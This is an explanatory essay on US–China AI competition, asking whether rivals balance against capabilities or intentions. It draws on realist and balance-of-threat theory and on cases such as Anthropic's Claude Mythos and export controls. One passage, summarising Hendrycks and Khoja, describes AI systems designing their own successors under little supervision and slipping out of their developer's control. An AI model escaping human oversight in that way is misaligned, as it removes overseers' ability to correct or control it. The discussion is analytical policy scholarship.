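# AI Arms Races: Whether Developers and States Respond to Rivals' Capabilities or to Their Intentions

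## What balancing means, and how to tell what a rival is reacting to

An AI arms race is a contest in which companies or governments speed up their work on artificial intelligence, or try to slow a rival's, because they fear what will happen if the rival gets ahead. In late 2026 the main contestants are the United States and China, along with a handful of companies in each, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about what drives such contests. Some think states react to what a rival can do, and others think they react to what they believe the rival wants. A third view is that leaders react to an image of the rival shaped more by bias and domestic politics than by the rival's actual capabilities or intentions. The disagreement matters in practice because reassurance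 might calm a rival that fears bad intentions but would do little for one that fears what the AI can do.

### Beijing and Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, by itself. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Under the name Project Glasswing, it offered a limited version to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other American organisations for defensive work.

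By August, officials in Beijing were worried that models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons, and they asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He cited what the models can do but did not allege that anyone had used them against China, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

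Either the model's abilities or Anthropic's aims would be enough to explain Beijing's reaction. A tool that finds flaws quickly and in bulk threatens anyone who runs software. As for its aims, Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lobbies to keep advanced chips out of China and has called the Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. Some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". But part of Chen's article fits neither explanation well. The first risk he listed was the use of generative AI by "hostile forces" to spread political rumours, a worry about the Party's hold on opinion that would exist without Mythos.

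### Capability, intention and the forms of balancing

An actor's capability is what its AI systems, and the resources behind them, can do now or soon. Resources count because chips and skilled staff today mean better models later. An actor's intention is what it would do with a capability if it could choose freely. Outsiders cannot observe intention, but they can listen to the actor's stated intention, which is what it says it would do, and guess from its conduct, as Beijing does from Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

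Balancing means acting to offset a rival's advantage by building up oneself, allying with others, or denying the rival what it needs. The alternative, joining the stronger side, is called bandwagoning. In AI, the plainest way to balance is to add computing power and speed up development. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, said in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. Chen's article, which David Cowhig translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), calls for self-reliance and for mobilising resources nationwide. The White House says it is "doubling down on innovation" to widen its lead. This extends an advantage rather than offsetting one, though the two can look much alike to the people doing them.

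AI coalitions have so far focused more on standards and access than on troops. China has helped launch a 29-member cooperation group and offers open models and training to developing economies. The Business Times describes this as a possible way to influence future standards.

Both the United States and China use export controls on AI technology. An analysis from Fudan University traces how American controls under President Biden spread from particular products to chip design, wafer fabrication, software tools, high-bandwidth memory and model training, until they targeted the entire process that produces China's frontier capability. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).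 Besides denying a rival inputs such as chips, a government can deny it customers by shutting it out of the domestic market. The US government has ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which China's commerce ministry condemned as suppression of Chinese enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The most drastic form of balancing is sabotage. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) places it among several attempts to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI.

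To count any of these acts as balancing, one has to show that the rival's advantage caused it, because each could have another motive. Z.ai would want a better model even if Mythos did not exist, since customers pay for better models, and an agency might drop foreign software just to protect its data.

### The security dilemma

Balancing can leave everyone less safe, including the side that started it. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the standard account of why. It uses the term security dilemma for a situation in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The navy was therefore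 a threat to those countries largely regardless of Britain's intentions.

Jervis explains the trap with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate to trap a stag all eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a lesser meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter has the same ranking:

1. everyone hunts the stag;
2. he chases a rabbit while the others stay at their posts;
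3. everyone chases rabbits;
4. he stays at his post while another runs off.

In a stag hunt, every hunter would most like to share the stag, but one who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. Similarly, the best outcome for a state is mutual disarmament, and the worst is to be disarmed while others are armed. Even a state that trusts its neighbour today has to consider how that neighbour's next government might behave.

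A state can wait and see only if it could survive being cheated; otherwise it must act on the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People today have much the same disagreement about how much damage a rival's lead in AI would do.

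Jervis then asks what makes the dilemma mild or severe, and settles on two variables.

One variable is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This affects arms races by determining how much a state must spend to offset a rival's new forces. Suppose fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of new offensive forces. A state then answers a rival's extra dollar with fifty cents, the rival answers that with twenty-five, and the increases shrink toward zero. If it takes two dollars to cancel one, each reply is bigger than the last. The offence-defence balance also affects crises, because a frightened state has a reason to strike when striking first gives an advantage.

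The other variable is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a threatening use of a technology from a harmless one. A fixed fort cannot be used to invade, while mobile heavy artillery, which can destroy forts, is most useful to an attacker. Many weapons fall in between. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but they made Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel possible. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning when a state starts buying offensive weapons, and specify which weapons to ban.

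Put together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states must behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars. | The dilemma remains, but one side's gain in safety costs the other less than it brings, so peaceful states can often live with each other's forces. |
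| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right box, but he places Europe before 1914 in two others. Leaders in those years reacted to their own mistaken estimate of the technology they had. They believed that offence had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as if they were in the top left box. Their actual technology, including trenches and machine guns, would have put them in the bottom right if they had understood it.

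Offensive and defensive AI capabilities are hard to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools that detect software vulnerabilities so that defenders can fix them may also help attackers exploit them. Mythos is a clear example, since Anthropic offers it to partners for defence while Beijing regards the same skill as a weapon. That puts AI in the top row, but its column, which depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defensive AI work can shift this balance in unpredictable ways, and cites one study suggesting that offence already has the edge in biosecurity. The evidence from cybersecurity is mildly encouraging. In mid-September 2026, Martin reported record numbers of vulnerability reports since June without a proportionate rise in attacks. Some defensive work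 even helps the rival. For example, a repair to FFmpeg also protects its Chinese users once they install it.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Most scholars would say that the AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found broad agreement that "technology race" fits better because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. The same scholars accept that such a race could contain a real arms race in military AI, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider arms-race dynamics already observable there. The involvement of companies makes the label fit even less well. A government has few uses for tanks, but a company may buy chips only to keep up with customer demand, so a build-up in computing power is poor evidence of hostile intent, or even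 of racing. Still, the security dilemma requires that what one side builds could hurt the other, not that anyone set out to make a weapon. Changing the label does not remove the danger of war either, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts see several ways a race could make war more likely.

### Four cases that pull capability and intention apart

It is hard to tell whether rivals were responding to Mythos's abilities or to its maker's apparent aims, because both would have prompted the same response. This difficulty is usual, since the rivals a state watches most closely tend to be both strong and unfriendly, and either quality can explain the state's behavior.

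People also infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why Hitler wanted more. If Britain had then rearmed faster, the decision could have fit both the theory that states respond to capabilities and the theory that they respond to intentions.

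With AI, it is also unclear whose intentions count. Anthropic has fought the Pentagon over safeguards on military use of its models, so the company and its government do not want the same things. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, Chinese commentators concluded from the dispute that nobody can trust an American AI system if Washington can compel access to it. By that reasoning, a developer's good intentions do very little to reassure a foreign government.

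The way around these problems is to look for separating cases, episodes in which a rival's capability and its apparent intention suggest different levels of threat. There are four kinds, and the three views imply different outcomes for each.

| Case | If capability drives reactions | If intention drives reactions | If perceptions and domestic interests drive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable friend | Friends hedge by building their own models or finding other suppliers | Little balancing; friends buy access and cooperate | Depends on the friend's image, and on who at home would profit from a national programme |
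| A hostile but weak rival | Little reaction until the rival comes near a dangerous capability | Early denial and coalitions, despite its weakness | Strong reaction where the enemy image is old or an agency's budget rests on it |
| A jump in capability, aims unchanged | Reaction soon after others learn of the jump, roughly in proportion to it | No more balancing than before | Reaction follows publicity, so a quiet jump may pass unnoticed |
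| A change in declared aims, capability unchanged | None | Easing or hardening, if rivals believe the declaration | Rivals fit the words into the picture they already have |

The first column broadly matches the views of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer. The second focuses more exclusively on intentions than Stephen Walt, who counts them as one source of threat alongside power.

The capable friend is probably the most telling case, since a friend's strength should cause no alarm if intentions are what matter. But friends can become unreliable without becoming hostile, which makes their allies' reactions harder to interpret. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign entities anywhere in the world, including those in allied countries. An ally that started building its own model the next week might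 have been worried about American power, American intentions, or just keeping its access to the models.

It is hard to tell what a state is reacting to when its rival is hostile but weak, because the rival may soon become stronger. A government that denies chips to a country with no advanced models may be responding to that country's hostility or to the capability it could have in a few years. Weak states can also get help from others. Kempkey and colleagues describe a working exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the weakest member of that group has more capability than its own laboratories provide. The clearest evidence for the intention view would be a state that works hard to contain a hostile rival with no prospect of becoming stronger soon, alone or with help, while ignoring a friendlier rival that is further ahead.

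Mythos comes close to being a case where a rival's capability jumped while its aims stayed the same. Anthropic's hostility to the Chinese government was on record well before April 2026, and Beijing's reported alarm came after the model. This somewhat favours the view that Beijing was reacting to capability. But on Walt's account, a jump by an already distrusted rival should also cause alarm, so a jump by a friend would be a better test. Anthropic's aims also did not stay entirely the same, as Project Glasswing launched on the same day as the model, with no Chinese partner among the members Anthropic named.

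On Saturday, September 12, Amodei argued in a blog post that AI capabilities were outrunning safeguards, and OpenAI was also calling for a slower pace. Chen's article appeared the next day and mentioned neither company's appeal, as The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* observes. This omission doesn't show that Beijing disregards declared aims unless capabilities also change, because Chen had very likely finished writing before Amodei's post appeared. Amodei had also proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, which Beijing may not have seen as a friendlier aim. A fair test needs a declaration that the rival has had time to absorb and that the speaker could not have made falsely without some sacrifice.

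## The case that actors respond to capabilities

Realists, who explain state behavior mainly through power and insecurity, doubt that any declaration could pass such a test. A government that means no harm and one that is playing for time would both promise restraint, and a state that confuses the two may not survive the mistake. Realists therefore argue that the safe course is to prepare for what a rival can do and give little weight to what it seems to want.

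### Waltz and Mearsheimer on power

Kenneth Waltz gave this view its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumes that no authority stands above states to protect them, a condition he calls anarchy, and that states want at least to survive. All states have to do much the same things to survive, so he distinguishes them by their capabilities. A state that grows much stronger than the rest could overpower them even if it has no plan to, so they arm or join the weaker coalition. Some of Waltz's evidence comes from alliances that shared values don't explain. Republican France and tsarist Russia had little in common politically, but both bordered a strong Germany when they allied in 1894.

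Waltz borrowed his reasoning from economics. Firms that ignore their competitors lose money and close, so the survivors behave alike whatever their owners wanted. Similarly, states that neglect their defences suffer for it, and others learn from their example. But he was describing a tendency, and he conceded that it yields only loose predictions, because domestic conditions can keep a state from balancing and nobody can say exactly when power is out of balance.

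In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations*, John Mearsheimer says that anarchy and the wish to survive make states compete only if they also cannot be certain of one another's intentions. If every state knew that its neighbours would always be peaceful, the lack of a world government would give it no reason to arm. His book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) therefore adds uncertainty about intentions to Waltz's assumptions, along with the assumptions that every great power has some ability to attack and that states choose their strategies rationally.

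The two men also disagree about how much power is enough. Waltz thinks a state that gathers too much will provoke others into combining against it. Mearsheimer answers that a state can rarely tell how much is enough, so it should take more whenever it safely can, and ideally dominate its whole region. In an AI race, Waltz's states would try to keep up, while Mearsheimer's would try to get as far ahead as possible. The White House's stated aim of widening its lead seems closer to Mearsheimer's view. Mearsheimer has held this position for 25 years, and India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* quotes him in 2026 as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

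### Why a cautious state plans for the worst

The argument from uncertainty to balancing runs as follows.

1. A state can count a rival's tanks and factories, but the rival's intentions exist only in the minds of a few leaders.
2. Leaders with aggressive plans have every reason to hide them, so their assurances will sound like anyone else's.
3. Intentions can change faster than arsenals. An election or a coup can replace a government overnight, while a fleet takes years to build. A state that waits for a rival to turn hostile before it starts arming will be too late.
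4. No higher authority will rescue a state that has guessed wrong.
5. A prudent state therefore arms against what its rival could do.

A country can have good reason to arm even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose conquest would cost a country all its wealth, and a defence programme costing 2 percent of that wealth would reliably prevent it. The programme is worth buying if the chance of attack is above 2 percent. If a friendly summit lowered the leaders' estimate from 30 percent to 5, they should still buy it. If the rival could destroy only a tenth of the country's wealth, the same programme would be worth buying only above 20 percent, and the summit would change the decision. The more damage a rival could do, the more certain a country has to be of the rival's good intentions before going without the defence.

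Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, objects that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal. A country that did so would give up anything to remove any risk, and no country does. If survival is one goal among several, the likelihood of an attack matters, and people judge that likelihood partly from intentions. The calculation above also ignores the security dilemma, since it assumes that the programme will not frighten the rival into arming.

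### Why the clues to intentions fail

If a state could reliably judge its rival's intentions, it would not have to respond to capabilities alone. It might judge them by what the rival is like at home or how it behaves abroad. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2015) concludes that neither is a reliable guide, and realists have a counterargument for each of the usual signs of intent.

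A rival that is democratic or shares a state's ideology may still become a threat. Democracies debate policy in the open and have rarely fought one another, but in 2000 Waltz asked who could say that a liberal democracy would remain one. Shared ideology did not stop Soviet and Chinese troops from fighting on their border in 1969, when both countries were communist.

Behaviour is easier to fake than capabilities. A peaceful state might buy only defensive weapons, but many weapons can be used for both attack and defence. It might join international institutions, but a state with hostile plans can join them too. Germany joined the League of Nations in 1926 and left in 1933. Even a long record of restraint is ambiguous, because a weak state has little choice but to behave, and its restraint doesn't show its neighbours how it would act with more power.

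In his later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato examines the friendships that seem to be the strongest evidence against his view, including those between Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He argues that in each case the two governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and therefore competed for security. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief from International Security, he applies the same reasoning to the present and warns of arms races, crises and possibly war.

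In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) disputed Rosato's original article, but Rosato has since hardened his position. Jervis thought the security dilemma could be mild or severe depending on the technology of the time. Rosato (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always caught in it and almost always compete.

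Rosato may well be right that governments are never confident about each other's intentions, but they can still act on a rough estimate. In the example above, a fall from 30 percent to 5 percent left the country far from certain but was enough to change its policy toward a rival of modest strength. His argument is therefore most convincing where a mistake would be fatal, as some writers on AI say it would be with superintelligence.

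### Superintelligence and the problem of trust

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, claim that states cannot trust a rival not to use it against them. They write that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. A country that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. States can survive most military disadvantages but might not survive this one, so even a small chance of misuse would be reason enough to act.

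On this view, rivals fear the capability gap between them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence unilaterally. Delaney and Peter Wildeford have questioned whether any state could get that far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI able to do all the research needed to build its successors could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

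They also describe a danger that does not depend on anyone wanting to do harm. A developer that lets AI design its own successors with little supervision may lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to worry, however good its intentions. This is probably the best argument for ignoring intentions in the case of AI, because it applies even to a developer everyone trusts. But it also gives outsiders a reason to care how careful the developer is, and a careful developer may have the same capabilities as a reckless one.

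Hendrycks and Khoja bring intentions back into their argument when they write that if a state hardened its AI projects against sabotage and dismissed demands to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". If conduct can reveal bad intentions, it can presumably offer some evidence of good ones. A realist might answer that friendly conduct is weaker evidence, because a hostile state can fake friendliness but a friendly state has little reason to fake hostility.

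Their claim is also a forecast, and their precedent for it is awkward. They compare sabotaging a rival's AI to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States has tolerated British and French nuclear weapons for decades, though these could do it far more damage than anything Iran has built.

### Companies and their customers

The argument applies to companies even without a fear of attack. If one developer releases a model that writes better software, competitors may lose customers to it, whether the developer's founders hope to dominate the industry or only to pay for safety research. A competitor that fails to improve loses revenue it needs for chips and staff. Waltz compared states to firms, so his reasoning applies more directly to AI developers, which are firms, than to states.

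Companies also face a worst case. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI can help make smarter AI. A company that believes this cannot comfortably sit out a round of development and expect to catch up later.

Still, a company has less reason than a state to assume the worst about its rivals. Courts enforce its contracts and protect its property, and its staff can find other jobs if it fails. A developer with a better model also takes customers from its rivals only if it sells that model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, the model could not draw ordinary customers away from OpenAI or Google. Those companies had to guess when Anthropic would sell something similar, which depended on its plans as well as its abilities.

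### The missing coalition against the United States

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other country. By Waltz's reasoning, other countries should have begun to ally against it, and he predicted that new challengers would emerge. For years, no coalition of great powers formed against it. Realists have offered several explanations.

One explanation is that balancing takes time. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) dates the return of a world with several great powers to about 2017, when China and Russia had enough economic and military strength to count as great powers, and writes that competition among them is now "back with a vengeance". But that is a delay of about 25 years, and a theory that allows for any delay can never be proved wrong. China also had good reasons to grow richer that had nothing to do with American power.

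In 2000 Waltz named the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and eventually Russia as the candidates to restore a balance of power. China and Russia, which distrusted the United States, went on to compete with it, while Japan and most of Europe remained its allies. We would expect this pattern if intentions mattered. Realists can reply that Japan and Europe wanted American protection from stronger neighbours, and the record since 1991 does not settle which explanation is right.

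Geography provides another defence. Mearsheimer argues that oceans make it very hard to conquer distant countries, so a state that dominates its own region, as the United States does, threatens others less than its total strength suggests. Christopher Layne objects that, on this account, water stops the United States from imposing its will on distant regions but does not stop powers in those regions from threatening it. Even if Mearsheimer's argument holds for armies, it would not apply to AI, because an ocean offers no protection against a cyberattack. If distance explains why nobody balanced against American power in the 1990s, a large American lead in AI should therefore provoke a much stronger reaction.

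Others have suggested that the United States was too strong to balance against. The weaker states would have had to act together, at great cost, and each had an incentive to leave the work to others. If so, a modest lead may provoke more resistance than an overwhelming one, which would give an AI developer a motive to pull ahead quickly.

### Armies, navies and AI

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010) argue that the missing coalition was never a puzzle. They say balance-of-power theory grew out of European history and applies to land powers on a continent, not to the global maritime system, where the leading power is the one that dominates the seas. To test this, they compared the alliances that great powers formed in the two systems over the last five centuries. For the maritime system, they also examined whether greater concentrations of power led to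 more and larger coalitions against the leader.

Great powers often balanced against states seeking to dominate Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with it more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what each kind of power can do. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and depose a government, while a navy generally cannot. Sea powers also want access to markets more than they want land, and they provide benefits that others want to share, such as a functioning trade system. The writer Norman Angell made a similar point in 1915. He asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on other countries' freedom.

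These findings count heavily against the idea that states balance against whoever is strongest. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that states react to capabilities, because an army and a navy are different capabilities. But Levy and Thompson's sea powers were both less able to conquer other great powers and less interested in doing so, so their study does not separate capability from intention. Either could explain why other states did not balance against Britain.

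America's lead in AI is currently somewhat like British sea power. Other countries can buy access to the models and may gain more from using them than from opposing their makers. The kind of superintelligence Hendrycks and Khoja describe would be more like an army that could cross any border. If the comparison holds, countries should mostly join the leader while its AI is mainly a commercial product, and turn against it as the AI becomes a way to disarm them. They might turn sooner if the leader cuts off their access, because they would lose the benefits that made them tolerate its strength.

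### Capabilities that are hard to read

A state can plan against a rival's capabilities only if it knows roughly what they are. Realists usually assume that it does, since armies and fleets are hard to hide. The largest AI data centres are conspicuous too, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that their size and heat make them difficult to put underground. The capabilities of the models inside are much less visible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate this difficulty, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that states could not monitor the limits they would need to enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict.

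AI also weakens the claim that intentions change faster than arsenals. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated research would produce superintelligence within months or years. Governments can change about as quickly, so an estimate of a rival's AI capabilities could go out of date as fast as a judgement of its aims.

A state that assumes the worst about capabilities it cannot see may balance against advances its rival has not made. If it instead relies on what the rival's developers announce about their models, it is trusting its rival on a matter its survival depends on, which realists advise against.

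## The case that actors respond to intentions

A state that cannot see what a rival's AI can do has more reason to consider the rival's intentions. Some scholars think governments have always judged their rivals' intentions and acted on those judgments. They agree with Waltz that power matters, but note that many countries live calmly beside a strong neighbour while arming against a weaker one that they think means them harm.

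### Walt's balance of threat

Stephen Walt gave this view its best-known form in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argues that states balance against the state that threatens them most, whether or not it is the most powerful. He names four sources of threat:

- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as its population and industry;
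- proximity, since a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one;
- offensive power, the part of a state's strength that it can use to attack others;
- aggressive intentions, as others perceive them.

Walt argues that states judge a threat by a rival's aggregate power, proximity, offensive power and perceived intentions. Capability matters in his account, but if two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive will provoke more opposition. In AI, chips and data centres would count towards aggregate power, and a model like Mythos towards offensive power. Proximity hardly matters for a cyberattack, so perceived intentions might count for more than they did in rivalries between armies.

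Waltz expected states to join the weaker coalition, but *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988) points to coalitions that were much stronger than the side they opposed.

| Coalition | Opponent | The coalition's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and Russia, First World War | Germany and Austria | 27.9 percent of world industrial production against 19.2 |
| United States, Britain and Soviet Union, Second World War | Germany | About 4.5 to 1 in defence spending |
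| United States and its allies, 1980s | Soviet Union and its allies | More than 3 to 1 in national output, nearly 2 to 1 in population |

Walt argues that Germany and the Soviet Union were more dangerous than their size suggested because they behaved more aggressively. But not every country that fought Germany chose to. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it. In the Cold War, Soviet tanks were in the middle of Germany while the United States was across an ocean, so Western Europe had reason to fear the Soviet Union whatever it thought of Stalin's aims.

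### Alliances in the Middle East

Walt's main evidence comes from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where governments often changed partners. According to Slantchev's (2001) review of *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Ideology had a modest effect, and foreign aid had little effect of its own. The region's governments cared little about the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union and allied against whichever neighbour worried them.

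Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was often that neighbour. In 1955 Iraq tried to lead the region through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance, and Syria, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Jordan sided with Egypt instead. Nasser's success then made him the greater danger. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with him and joined Iraq, and by 1962 his propaganda against other Arab governments had left Egypt isolated. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967 and Nasser died in 1970, Egypt stopped trying to dominate the region. In 1973 Egypt and Syria led the first effective Arab alliance against Israel.

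This sequence is some of Walt's better evidence that states respond to intentions, because Egypt was still large and well armed when its neighbours stopped opposing it. But the 1967 war had weakened Egypt's army as well as curbing its ambitions, so its neighbours also had less reason to fear its capabilities.

Walt's 1988 article adds the cases of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the war, and Moscow backed separatist governments there. Iran was weak and American diplomats promised it little, but on 17 October the Shah ordered his prime minister to remove the communists from the cabinet. Washington did not announce that it would sell Iran arms until eleven days later. Iran was resisting the nearer and more aggressive of the two great powers while asking the stronger one for help. That fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's, although proximity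 alone might again explain it.

Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, disputes Walt's reading of the Middle East. He analysed two databases of events between governments, together covering 1948 to 1993, and found that Israel's main adversaries were more united than divided into the 1970s. He attributes this to Arab nationalism, which limited what any Arab leader could be seen to do. If he is right, shared identity did more to unite these states than Walt allows.

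Schweller (1994) makes a different criticism in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Walt treats bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, but Schweller points out that states also join the stronger side because they hope to gain from it. The same is probably true of AI. A government that builds its public services on American models may have concluded that American intentions are good, or it may just want the best models.

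### How a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful

If states react to intentions, a state that wants only security would benefit from making that known. Rosato doubts that it can, but Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who both disputed his article, have each explained how it might do so.

In *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), Glaser starts from much the same assumptions as Waltz but concludes that cooperation is sometimes the best way for a state to serve its own interests. Arming can backfire because of the security dilemma, so, according to George Washington University's account of his theory, it is "a grave mistake" for a state to consider only power when choosing its strategy. A state that buys only defensive weapons or accepts limits on offensive ones gives up the means of attack. A state planning a conquest would lose far more by doing this, so rivals can learn something about a state's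 intentions from the choice. Scholars call such an act a costly signal, because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by it.

In a reply in the journal *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer objects that Glaser's theory is normative and does not explain how states behave. Glaser could be right that governments should look for signs of good intentions even if most never do.

In Kydd's model, the gesture has to be the right size. A hostile government will copy one that is too small, and a peaceful government will not dare to make one that is too big, because a hostile rival could exploit the resulting weakness. A gesture of the right size exists if peaceful governments will risk more for cooperation than hostile ones will. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning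 to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops, though one who was short of money might have cut them anyway.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on people in a laboratory. They found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted, so people seem to draw conclusions about one another from costly signals. It is harder to test whether governments do the same when a mistake could mean conquest.

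### Political aims and the AI race

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that political aims explain the AI race. Adapting a line from the strategist Colin Gray, they write that "tech-races are about politics". In their view, the United States and China want different world orders, and each wants AI for the power to shape the outcome. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also describes a contest over whose vision of world order will prevail. If political aims drive the race, a treaty limiting AI would not remove its cause.

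Dodge and Hochberg also believe that a democracy's lead poses a different kind of threat from an autocracy's. American courts and institutions would hold the United States to a treaty, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China did not have to obey it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. By the same reasoning, an American promise not to abuse a lead in AI would be more credible than a Chinese one.

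The rule of law may restrain a democracy's use of force less than this suggests. American presidents bombed Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without first asking Congress, and the Trump administration held that it did not need approval to strike Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A government in Beijing or Tehran would probably find that record more relevant than American compliance with arms treaties.

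Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also suggests that governments often fail to respond to intentions. They complain that the democracies did not arm enough even after Hitler became open about his aims, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions China only twice, neither time in connection with Beijing's political goals. If Washington is racing without much thought for what China wants, something else must be driving it. Walt argues that the slow response to Hitler ended once events had removed any confusion about his aims. But this makes the theory hard to test, since one can always explain a slow response by saying that the rival's aims were not yet clear.

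Their recommendations look much like those of someone who fears China's capabilities. They see no prospect of changing China's aims, so they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and tools it needs to keep up.

### Restraint from a position of overwhelming power

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states could not trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could earn that trust. They doubt that AI will necessarily provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. But a rival that expected the United States to gain one might launch a preventive attack, striking now because it thinks its position will be worse later, even if its fear was mistaken.

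Patell and Guest define restraint as showing that the United States would not threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made this easy. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest because a war with China would severely harm even the winner. During the Cold War, the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to preserve a stable peace rather than to maximise its chances of winning a nuclear war.

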